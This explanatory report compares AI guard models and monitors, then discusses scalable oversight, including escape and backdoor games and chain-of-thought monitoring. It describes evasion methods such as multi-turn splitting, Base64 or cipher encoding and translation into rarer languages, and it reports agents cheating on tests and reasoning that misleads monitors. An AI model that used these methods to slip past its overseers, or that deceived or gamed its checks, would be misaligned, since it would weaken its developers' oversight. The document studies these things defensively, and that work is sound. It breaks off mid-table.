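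Young reports large drops in accuracy from the public prompts to the new ones, but the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that approved everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 percentage points without any change in its behaviour. The last column below gives an estimate of this effect, calculated by applying each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts to the mix in each set.

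| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop, in percentage points | Drop expected from the mixture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |

Qwen3Guard's drop of 57.2 points is the largest in the test, and the mixture explains almost none of it. A Granite model from IBM had the smallest drop, 6.5 points (6.3 in one of Young's charts), which Young calls the best generalisation. However, the model did poorly on both sets, and in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. With only 145 new prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test can't distinguish a drop of 6.5 from no drop.

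Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts or learned their style too closely, but acknowledges that the test can't prove either. The new prompts might also be harder to judge. One of Young's samples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an honest security officer could ask. Blocking it might raise a guard model's score on this test but lower its score on a test of over-refusal.

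In two families, the smaller model had the higher overall accuracy:

| Guard model | All prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |

The small Llama Guard model got far more harmful prompts right than the larger one, but also far more harmless ones wrong. If both kinds of prompt counted equally, the two sizes would score about 61% and 60%, so the small model mostly made a different trade-off. The case for the small ShieldGemma model is stronger because it gave up little accuracy on harmless prompts. But when Young tried seven ways of phrasing its instructions, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much wider spread than its 7.7-point lead over the 9-billion-parameter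 version.

*TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content, the opposite of Young's result. Whether a guard model seems too broad or too narrow can therefore depend on the test prompts, the instructions and the threshold.

### When the training method matters more than size

The chatbot may approve a late return in a message, or an agent may record it as a command in a log. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to recognise the same case across such forms. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite them as conversations, records of one agent's actions and records of several agents working together.

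Ordinary training asks only for the right verdict on each example. Pham and colleagues added a contrastive loss, a penalty that is small when the network represents two versions of the same case similarly. For an example i and another version p of the same case with the same label, the penalty is

−log( exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / (the sum of exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) over all comparison examples a) ).

Each z is a list of numbers that summarises one example, and zᵢ · zₚ is larger when two summaries are more alike. The constant τ, set to 0.07, makes the penalty sensitive to small differences. Reducing the penalty pulls the summaries of different versions of one case together and pushes those of other cases away, so the network gains little from encoding whether an example is a chat or a log. Another penalty discourages confidence higher than the model's accuracy justifies.

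Pham and colleagues tested the models on formats and rules that were absent from training. The scores below are F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | Agent records | Policy violations by agents | Custom rules in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| 4 billion | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
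| 8 billion | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
| 0.6 billion, without the contrastive loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |

Making the model 13 times larger raised the average by about half a point, while removing the contrastive loss lowered it by 20.5 points. The second figure may overstate the benefit of the contrastive loss, because that loss interacts with the other extra penalty. A model with neither penalty scored 7.5 points higher than the one that lacked only the contrastive loss. Adding the contrastive loss to ordinary training raised the average by about 13.5 points, still far more than the gain from size.

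The confidence penalty made thresholds more dependable. Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that a model would decide at least 80% of their own held-out cases and pass the rest to a reviewer. On the three unfamiliar tests, a model decided only 34% to 42% of cases without the penalty and 73% to 78% with it.

### Evaluators that read the rule at run time

A guard model with a fixed list of harms has no category for late returns. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on actions that are allowed or forbidden depending on who has given permission. For example, an assistant may issue a refund while it holds delegated authority, but not after somebody withdraws that authority. Qwen3Guard, which uses a fixed list, approved all 80 permitted actions and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

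Other evaluators take the written rule as part of their input, so a shop can change 60 days to 30 without retraining the evaluator. This removes some of the steps at which the enforced rule can come to differ from the written one, but the model still has to apply a rule it was not trained on. Results from two families of models suggest that this takes more capacity than judging familiar kinds of harm.

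| Models and test | Smallest model | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover and colleagues, six standard safety tests (F1) | 79.5 (1.7 billion) | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Hoover and colleagues, new rules (F1) | 65.2 (1.7 billion) | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, their own test (accuracy) | 82.6% (0.6 billion) | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| Feng and colleagues, the same new rules (accuracy) | 51.4% (0.6 billion) | 71.8% | 76.8% |

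The new rules come from DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' set of 543 test conversations, whose rules do not appear in its training data. Model size helped much more on these rules than on the familiar tests. Feng and colleagues' smallest model flagged about 76% of the conversations that broke a rule and 73% of those that didn't, so almost nothing it had learned carried over to the new rules.

UniGuard is the main evidence against this conclusion, because its smallest model did as well on DynaBench as its largest. It started from the same family of guard models as Feng and colleagues' models, which suggests that better training can make up for small size. But the two sets of results are hard to compare directly, because on the same 543 conversations Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 3.7 for the unmodified 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, while Pham and colleagues measured 70.4. Much of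 that gap must come from differences in how they presented the rules or interpreted the answers.

Size also made little difference in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the same models before their training as evaluators. Under this scoring, a model that judged each of five policies with 86% accuracy would score only 47% if its errors were independent. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples of one rule can still do better than a model that reasons from the text. Such a classifier may be the better choice for an organization whose rule rarely changes.

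### Telling capacity errors from data errors

Guard models from different companies differ in both size and training data, so a comparison between them can't show which of the two causes an error. To find out, a developer has to change one and keep the other fixed.

Hoover and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on standard safety data, and it scored an F1 of 33.3 on the new rules. The same model scored 75.4 when trained on DynaBench's varied rules, so most of the first version's errors came from its training data rather than a lack of capacity.

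Enlarging the model while keeping the data fixed tests the other possible cause, limited capacity. When Feng and colleagues did this with their three models, the smallest wrongly flagged 73% of the conversations that broke none of the new rules and the largest only 21%, although both caught about three-quarters of the violations. With that training data, applying an unfamiliar rule therefore seems to require capacity. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, whose training data already includes many harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, going from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters reduced the false positive rate only from 4.3% to 3.5%. Larger models may also have more background knowledge from their original training, so this kind of comparison doesn't completely isolate capacity.

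A developer can also test for a particular shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) selects examples that contain a suspicious cue but have the opposite label to the one it suggests, and checks whether the classifier is wrong more often on these than on examples without the cue. The shop could collect conversations that mention refunds but follow the rule. If the classifier flags 20% of them, but only 1% of harmless conversations that don't mention refunds, it is probably relying on the word. The shop can then retrain the same model on paired examples. If the difference disappears, the original training data caused the problem. If it remains, but disappears when a larger model is trained on the same pairs, the small model probably lacked the capacity to compare dates.

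Other apparent over-refusals happen because the system can't read the evaluator's answer. Jing and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter model for a detailed review of each action, and their system blocked the action whenever it couldn't read the model's answer. The system allowed no forbidden actions, but it allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. When they forced the model's answers into a fixed format, the system still allowed no forbidden actions, and it allowed 71 of the permitted ones.

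## Which harms smaller guard models miss

Smaller guard models nearly match larger ones on requests whose wording makes the harm obvious. They more often fall behind when judging a model's replies and written reasoning, and some miss more attacks when the user writes in another language. However, training data and the choice of threshold can matter more than size. It helps to sort harms by what an evaluator needs to recognise them.

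| What recognition takes | Example |
|---|---|
| Familiar wording | A direct request for help with making a weapon |
| Context across a long exchange | Innocent questions whose answers together form forbidden instructions |
| Another language | An instruction to an agent, written in Amharic |
| Domain knowledge | An advertisement that breaks a country's consumer law |
| Foreseeing the effect of an action | A robot about to water a plant that stands above a power strip |

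### What an F1 score measures

Most of these studies report F1, which combines recall with precision and can also be written as a count:

F1 = 2 × harms caught / (harms present + items flagged).

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Very different guards can have the same score, as in this made-up test with 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

| | Guard X | Guard Y | Guard Z |
|---|---|---|---|
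| Harmful prompts caught | 400 | 440 | 490 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9 | 60 | 124 |
| F1 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

X misses ten times as many harmful prompts as Z. A small guard's lower F1 may come from more false alarms rather than more missed harm.

F1 also depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful. If only 1,000 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, Y would catch 880 of them and raise 11,880 false alarms. Its F1 would fall to 12.8 even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Scores from different test sets are therefore not comparable.

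### Familiar wording

GLiGuard, from May 2026, is the smallest guard to come close to the leaders, with 0.3 billion parameters. Most guard models generate their verdict one token at a time, but GLiGuard takes in the text and a list of possible labels, such as "unsafe" or "violence", and scores all the labels in one pass. On short texts it took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 milliseconds for a guard with 8 billion parameters.

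*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares the guard model of the same name with six guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters. GLiGuard's average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7. The best model, PolyGuard-Qwen (7 billion parameters), averaged 89.4, while ShieldGemma (27 billion) averaged 69.6.

Size makes a similarly small difference within model families. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that Qwen3Guard's average F1 score on seven sets of prompts was 84.7 with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.6 with 4 billion and 86.2 with 8 billion. The paper's own two models, trained on the same data, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts at 0.8 billion parameters and 7.7% at 4 billion. The larger model's false positive rate is uncertain, because the 3.5% mentioned earlier comes from the abstract, while the results table gives 4.7%, slightly above the smaller model's 4.3%. If the table is right, the larger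 model caught more harmful prompts partly because it flagged more prompts overall.

GLiGuard's mistakes suggest that it relies on vocabulary. It flagged the harmless fragments "Like a gun?" and "Her email inbox," but missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories and a question about aiming for large vehicles to "take out more cars". Zaratiana and colleagues did not examine the larger guards' mistakes in the same way, so it is unclear whether a larger guard would have caught these cases.

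### Context across a long exchange

A user can split a forbidden request into several questions that are each acceptable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the problem as a harmful conversation in which every turn, judged alone, scores below the guard's threshold. By this definition, a guard of any size will miss the harm if it is given only one turn at a time, so extra capacity can help only when the guard also has the earlier turns.

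Small guards can still perform poorly when given the whole conversation. Mishra and colleagues tested two on full transcripts and measured AUROC, the chance that a guard rates a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Both scored about 1 on computer-generated conversations. On 972 conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) scored 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) scored 0.695. The harmful conversations came from a collection of deliberate attacks and the harmless ones from ordinary shared chats, so a guard could have done well partly by telling the two collections apart.

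A specialised detector can also outperform a more capable general model. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that condenses each turn, compares the turns with one another, and returns to the details when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 of 93.9, about 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7, and half the false positive rate.

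Guards that read only a limited length of text may also miss harms spread across a long input. HaloGuard's training examples contain at most 1,200 tokens, so its developers split longer inputs into overlapping windows and flag the whole input if any window looks unsafe. This should catch a harmful request buried in harmless filler, but it could still miss a harm whose parts fall in different windows and look innocent separately.

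### Reasoning traces and replies

An overseen model's chain of thought may contain harmful material even when its reply doesn't. In an example from *TRACE* (August 2026), a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses, but its reasoning describes ways to conceal the mace. A guard has to find such a passage in a long text that may also discuss why the request is wrong.

The table gives F1 scores for the smallest and largest guard in each family that TRACE tested at more than one size.

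| Family and parameter counts | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 and 8 billion | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 and 8 billion | 85.5 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 81.5 → 83.6 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 and 8 billion | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 68.7 → 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 and 9 billion | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 50.4 → 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 and 8 billion | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 |

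The larger model scored higher every time. In the three families that did best on prompts, size helped most on reasoning traces. YuFeng-XGuard gained almost nothing on prompts but nearly 8 points on traces. This may be because developers train most guards on prompts and replies, so traces are unfamiliar to the guards. Size also helped more with unfamiliar rules in the tests by Hoover and colleagues. The researchers describe the result as better detection of unsafe content, but the scores are F1, so some of the gain may come from fewer false alarms.

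Encoded text is an exception. Some of TRACE's prompts hide the request in a simple cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On reasoning traces that followed such prompts, the smaller Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 44.6 and the larger one 1.9. PolyGuard's smaller model also beat its larger one, by 38.2 to 15.3, but YuFeng-XGuard's smaller model scored 5.5 and its larger one 38.9. A small guard might do well here because it can read the encoded text or because it flags anything strange, and the F1 scores don't show which.

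### Another language

Small guards don't necessarily do worse in a widely used language other than English. On TRACE's prompts, 17 of the 18 guards, including all the small ones, scored higher in Chinese than in English.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested less common languages. They gave 19 guards the records of agents at work and asked whether each agent's next step was safe. Of the 1,220 steps, 352 were unsafe. The researchers translated only the user's instruction, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They also made a trivial change to the spacing to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

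Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. In guards with 12 billion or more, the only significant changes were in false alarms, and the large ones were increases. The table shows selected results, with changes in percentage points.

| Guard and parameter count | Recall in English | False positive rate in English | Main changes after translation |
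|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano, 9 billion | 54.0% | 17.2% | Recall fell by 3.1 to 7.4 in all five languages |
| Safiron, 8 billion | 41.2% | 18.3% | Recall fell by about 3 in Turkish and Amharic |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 86.4% | 26.2% | Recall fell by 3.1 in Swahili |
| TS-Guard, 7.6 billion | 89.2% | 7.1% | False alarms rose by 1.8 to 3.6 in German, Turkish and Amharic |
| ShieldAgent, 7 billion | 91.8% | 43.8% | False alarms fell by 3.8 to 7.6 in all five languages |
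| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 100% | 30.3% | False alarms rose by 2.0 in Turkish and 2.8 in Amharic |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | 97.7% | 33.8% | False alarms rose by 4.1 to 5.0 in German, Turkish and Amharic |

For Nemotron Nano, the loss of 7.4 points in Amharic means that about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps got through.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this pattern a tendency rather than a threshold, and give exceptions. TS-Guard over-blocked, as the mid-sized guards did, while ShieldAgent raised fewer false alarms after translation without losing recall. Two larger guards, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters and GLM 5.2, also raised slightly fewer false alarms. The four guards built for agents changed their verdicts more than general models of similar size.

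Part of what looks like an effect of size may come from how readily each guard blocks. Several of the larger open guards caught every unsafe step in English but also blocked about a third of the safe ones. Such a guard can rate an attack as somewhat less risky after translation and still block it. Nemotron Nano, by contrast, already missed 46% of unsafe steps in English. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 caught 98.9% of unsafe steps in English and lost no recall in any other language, although the 9-billion-parameter version lost some.

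The study also provides little evidence on whether guards recognise harm written in another language, because the agents' actions and the material they read were not translated. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's instruction, so its stability across languages doesn't show that it judged the Amharic instructions well. The test includes only 58 different instructions, and a few of them had large effects. For example, one Turkish request for a hotel recommendation raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

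### Domain knowledge

Only an evaluator that knows the relevant law or culture can recognise some violations. The closest evidence comes from *CHILLGuard*, in which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained guards to enforce Chinese content regulations. The rules cover 31 types of violation, including political speech that other countries permit. Many training prompts disguise their meaning with irony, cultural allusions or words that sound alike.

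Yu and colleagues trained models of three sizes by the same method, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly than comparing models from different companies. The table gives F1 scores on the team's own test.

| Type of violation | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Core socialist values" | 82.2 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| Discrimination | 83.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Commercial violations | 73.9 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
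| Infringement of personal rights | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Safety requirements for particular services | 80.2 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| All | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

The smallest model scored 3 to 12 points lower on every type of harm, but the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored almost the same. Commercial violations were the hardest type for all three models, perhaps because they depend most on legal detail. However, the test data comes from much the same process as the training data. Averaged over nine datasets, eight of them from other researchers, the three models scored 74.9, 77.9 and 77.8. The study doesn't separate knowledge of the rules from skill at recognizing disguised language, or cover the technical expertise a guard would need to judge a laboratory protocol.

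### Foreseeing the effect of an action

A normally harmless action can be dangerous when a robot does it in the wrong place. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained guards with 2 and 4 billion parameters to judge whether a robot's next action is dangerous, given a picture of the scene and the action as text. The training data pairs dangerous cases, such as watering a plant with a power strip under it, with safe variations. In one variation, the robot moves the power strip away instead of watering the plant, so a guard that reacts to any power strip would get it wrong. In another, the power strip is gone.

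The researchers then tested the guards on 329 real photographs, each paired with a proposed action. When a model correctly identified a danger, they also checked whether it named the right hazard.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Correct hazards |
|---|---|---|
| EmbGuard, 2 billion | 51.6% | 7.4% |
| EmbGuard, 4 billion | 54.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen-3-VL, 235 billion | 49.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 33.4% |
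| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 29.3% |

The small guards were nearly as accurate as the large models, but mainly because every model did badly. Dangerous and safe cases were roughly balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. People scored 85.6% on a sample. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also well behind the leading models of late 2026. The models made different kinds of mistake. Gemini judged 83.3% of the safe cases dangerous, whereas the specialised guards raised fewer false alarms.

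The small guards fell far behind in naming the hazard, which affects what the robot does next. When Choi and colleagues gave planning models the correct hazard and type of risk, the planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% when given the wrong hazard. General models also tended to predict visually obvious dangers such as fire and overlook crushing, contamination and chemical exposure, which require some thought about causes or later effects. The specialised guards were more balanced.

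### Why the studies disagree about size

TRACE found that guards built on Qwen models generally did better than similar-sized guards built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Guards in the same family can also differ in more than size. The small Llama Guard 3, for example, is built on Llama 3.2 and the large one on Llama 3.1. In TRACE, the larger model did better in both the Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma families, whereas in Young's test the smaller model had the higher accuracy in both.

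A small guard model can outperform a larger one that was trained less well. Yu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.9 when trained only on their initial dataset, while their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 82.7 after two further rounds of training with new, harder examples.

Similarity between training and test data can have the same effect. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuardTrain, and one of its tests is the companion set, WildGuardTest. The two sets contain different prompts but share a style and a labelling policy, so GLiGuard's score of 87.5 on WildGuardTest may overstate its performance elsewhere.

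Mislabelled test examples make small differences between guards even harder to interpret. GLiGuard was marked wrong for flagging "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which the test labels safe. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their models' apparent errors and concluded that most of the harms the models seemed to miss were labelling mistakes. They were judging their own product by their own rules, but mislabelling could easily account for a gap of one or two points between guards.

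The threshold can have a larger effect than any of these. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. On Yu and colleagues' test, counting "controversial" as unsafe raised the F1 of the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 46.7 to 74.0, and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 43.8 to 76.3. The two models' scores differed by less than 3 points under either setting. To find out whether small guards miss more harm, researchers would have to compare the guards' recall for each type of harm at the same false positive rate, which none of these studies does.

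### What an average can hide

A guard can have high overall recall even if it misses one type of harm completely. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 10 concern biological weapons. A guard that catches 90% of the others and none of those 10 has a recall of 89.1%. If it also caught 9 of those 10, its recall would be 90%. The difference of 0.9 points is smaller than the gap between GLiGuard and the best guard on prompts.

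On replies, GLiGuard averaged 82.7 across four tests, just behind the 84.1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, but these averages hide large differences in the results on individual tests.

| Test of replies | GLiGuard | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.0 | 87.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5 | 70.5 |
| BeaverTails | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 74.3 | 92.1 |

GLiGuard is nearly 18 points behind on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal. PolyGuard-Qwen, which had the best average on prompts, scored only 63.4 on XSTest, so a larger model doesn't necessarily score well.

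Yu and colleagues' test includes categories that some guards miss almost entirely. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 58.8 on one type of political violation but 1.8 on another. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 1.1 on the second type, so tripling the size barely helped. Google designed ShieldGemma to detect sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, and a larger model with the same list of harms will still let through violations that aren't on the list.

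## How oversight weakens as the overseen model pulls ahead

An unchanged evaluator can become less effective as the model it oversees improves. The difference in ability between the two is called the capability gap. Tests of guard models on a fixed set of prompts can't measure the effect of this gap, because the text the guard models judge stays the same. To measure it, researchers have to vary the ability of both the evaluator and the model it oversees.

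### How a gap becomes a chance of success

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game. One player, the Guard, tries to prevent or expose misbehaviour, and the other, the Houdini, tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles against one another. From the win rates, the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

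p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of games, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, which reflect people's preferences between models' answers. They then assumed that skill at a game, E, depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

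- E = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

A model's skill at a game rises with its general ability only between two thresholds, g₁ and g₂, where each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Below g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, and a little more ability doesn't help. Above g₂, it already plays as well as possible. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern. Models wrote programs that took turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 won. Skill stopped rising once models had found the winning strategy.

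The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose a Guard is evenly matched with one Houdini, then faces another with 400 more points of general ability. If the Houdini's slope is 1, the new one has 400 more points of skill, and the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. With a slope of 0.5 the chance falls to 24%, and with a slope of 0 it stays at 50%.

### Results from four games

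| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players try to identify the one who is secretly eliminating them | Helps both sides, the Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps the Guard, but barely changes the Houdini's rating | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Helps both sides, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
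| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Helps the Guard, but barely changes the Houdini's rating | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win. Engels and colleagues calculated all four figures from lines fitted to the ratings, and allowed for a chain of several overseers where that would help.

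Oversight can have a low success rate for reasons other than the capability gap. In Wargames, more capable Houdinis were hardly any better at escaping, so the 9.4% success rate probably reflects how hard the game was for a weak Guard to win against any Houdini. The model that narrated the game also decided whether the AI had escaped, so its judgement affected every result.

The games give mixed support to the assumption that greater general ability helps a model deceive its evaluator. In Mafia, detection improved faster with ability than deception did. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked as required. Among the programs that did, flaws written by more capable models were no harder for the Guard to find. Engels and colleagues add that many of these flaws would be obvious to a person, and that models told to misbehave may act differently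 from models that developed the tendency in training.

### Chains of overseers

A developer could try to bridge a large gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage.

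Suppose the general gap is 800 points, both slopes are 1, and a Guard is 600 points better at the game than a Houdini of equal general ability.

| Stages | General gap at each stage | Success at each stage | Success at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% |

Smaller steps make each stage safer, but every extra stage adds another chance of failure, so about four stages work best in this example. The benefit of using several stages depends on the Guard's 600-point advantage. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability were evenly matched, one stage across a 400-point gap would succeed 9% of the time and two stages only 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one stage is best in that case, when both slopes are 1.

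Even the best chain in the table would be a poor safeguard if a failure were permanent. A developer who repeated it for two generations of models would have a 47% chance of succeeding both times. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, but an overseer that wrongly approves a deceptive model gives that model the job of overseeing the next one.

### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

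A monitor has an advantage that most of these games leave out if it can read the overseen model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much this helps, using 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
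- Process tests use problems with few routes to a solution, such as a mathematical problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property tests use a fact about the result that researchers can check reliably, such as whether an agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that fact.

OpenAI scores monitors with G-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of negative cases the monitor correctly passes. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

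In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the agent's actions and final answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. An exception was a test of whether models change their behaviour to please the user, where even the chain of thought revealed little.

More capable monitors generally did better, and extra thinking time helped monitors more when they could see the chain of thought. This is likely because a long chain of thought contains evidence that a hurried reader would miss. When a monitor sees only actions, extra thinking can't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one that looks identical. A developer can therefore partly compensate for a weak monitor by giving it more time to think, and this works best when the overseen model writes down what it is doing.

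A monitor can also ask the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy". This helped most when the agent's original reasoning was brief. The chain of thought the agent produced in response was more revealing than its answer. OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls the results preliminary.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also make a monitor worse. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a comparison of monitoring methods from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that this reasoning could mislead judges on tasks where the agent might cheat to earn a higher score. The best method on average was "blind debate", in which the judge reads other models' arguments about the agent but not the record of what the agent did.

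The other result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's technical documentation for the model gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The reasoning may have offered convincing excuses, or it may have made the monitor less likely to flag anything, in which case false alarms would have fallen too. The monitor missed more violations with the chain of thought even though it was the newer model and had no obvious capability gap to overcome.

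### A minimum level or a maximum gap

Developers need to know whether a monitor must reach a fixed level of ability or stay within a certain distance of the model it oversees. If a fixed level is enough, a monitor that reaches it could remain useful for several generations of overseen models. If the gap matters, developers will have to keep upgrading the monitor.

Researchers who use language models to judge debates have informally described something like a capability threshold. With prompting alone, they found it very hard to get a weaker judge to seriously consider that a debater might be lying. The judge often accepted the dishonest side's argument despite clear evidence against it. Using a more capable judge mostly solved the problem. They interpret this to mean that a monitor must be capable enough to consider that what it has been told is false. They had made little or no attempt to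 fix the weaker judge with further training.

*No One Monitor Fits All* also reports a capability threshold, based on five monitor models, five methods and two types of task. GPT-5 did well by reading the case directly, without any special method. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from every method. This fits the idea that a monitor needs some minimum ability to benefit much from these methods, but five models are too few to show whether the benefit appears suddenly or gradually.

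Neither piece of evidence settles the question, because replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raises its absolute level and narrows the gap at the same time. The model used by Engels and colleagues separates the two effects. On the sloping part of their curves, the Guard's lead in skill is

c + (α_G − α_H)g − α_H × Δ,

where g is the Guard's general ability, Δ is the general gap, α_G and α_H are the two slopes, and c is a constant for the game. The gap matters only to the extent that α_H is above zero. In Debate and Wargames it was close to zero, so the Guard's own level mattered and the gap hardly did. In Backdoor Code and Mafia the gap mattered as well.

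This only partly supports the threshold view, because the Guards improved steadily in Debate and Wargames and did not jump at a particular level. The Debate result is also partly due to the rules, which give the dishonest debater an opponent who tries to expose it, so improvements in the debaters partly cancel out. An ordinary monitor has no such opponent to help it.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views by testing many monitors on many overseen models, with the same evidence and false positive rate. The table shows the recall expected under each view, using made-up numbers and a threshold at a rating of 1,400.

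| Monitor's rating | Overseen model's rating | Gap | If only a threshold matters | If only the gap matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 1,200 | 1,600 | 400 | 30% | 30% |
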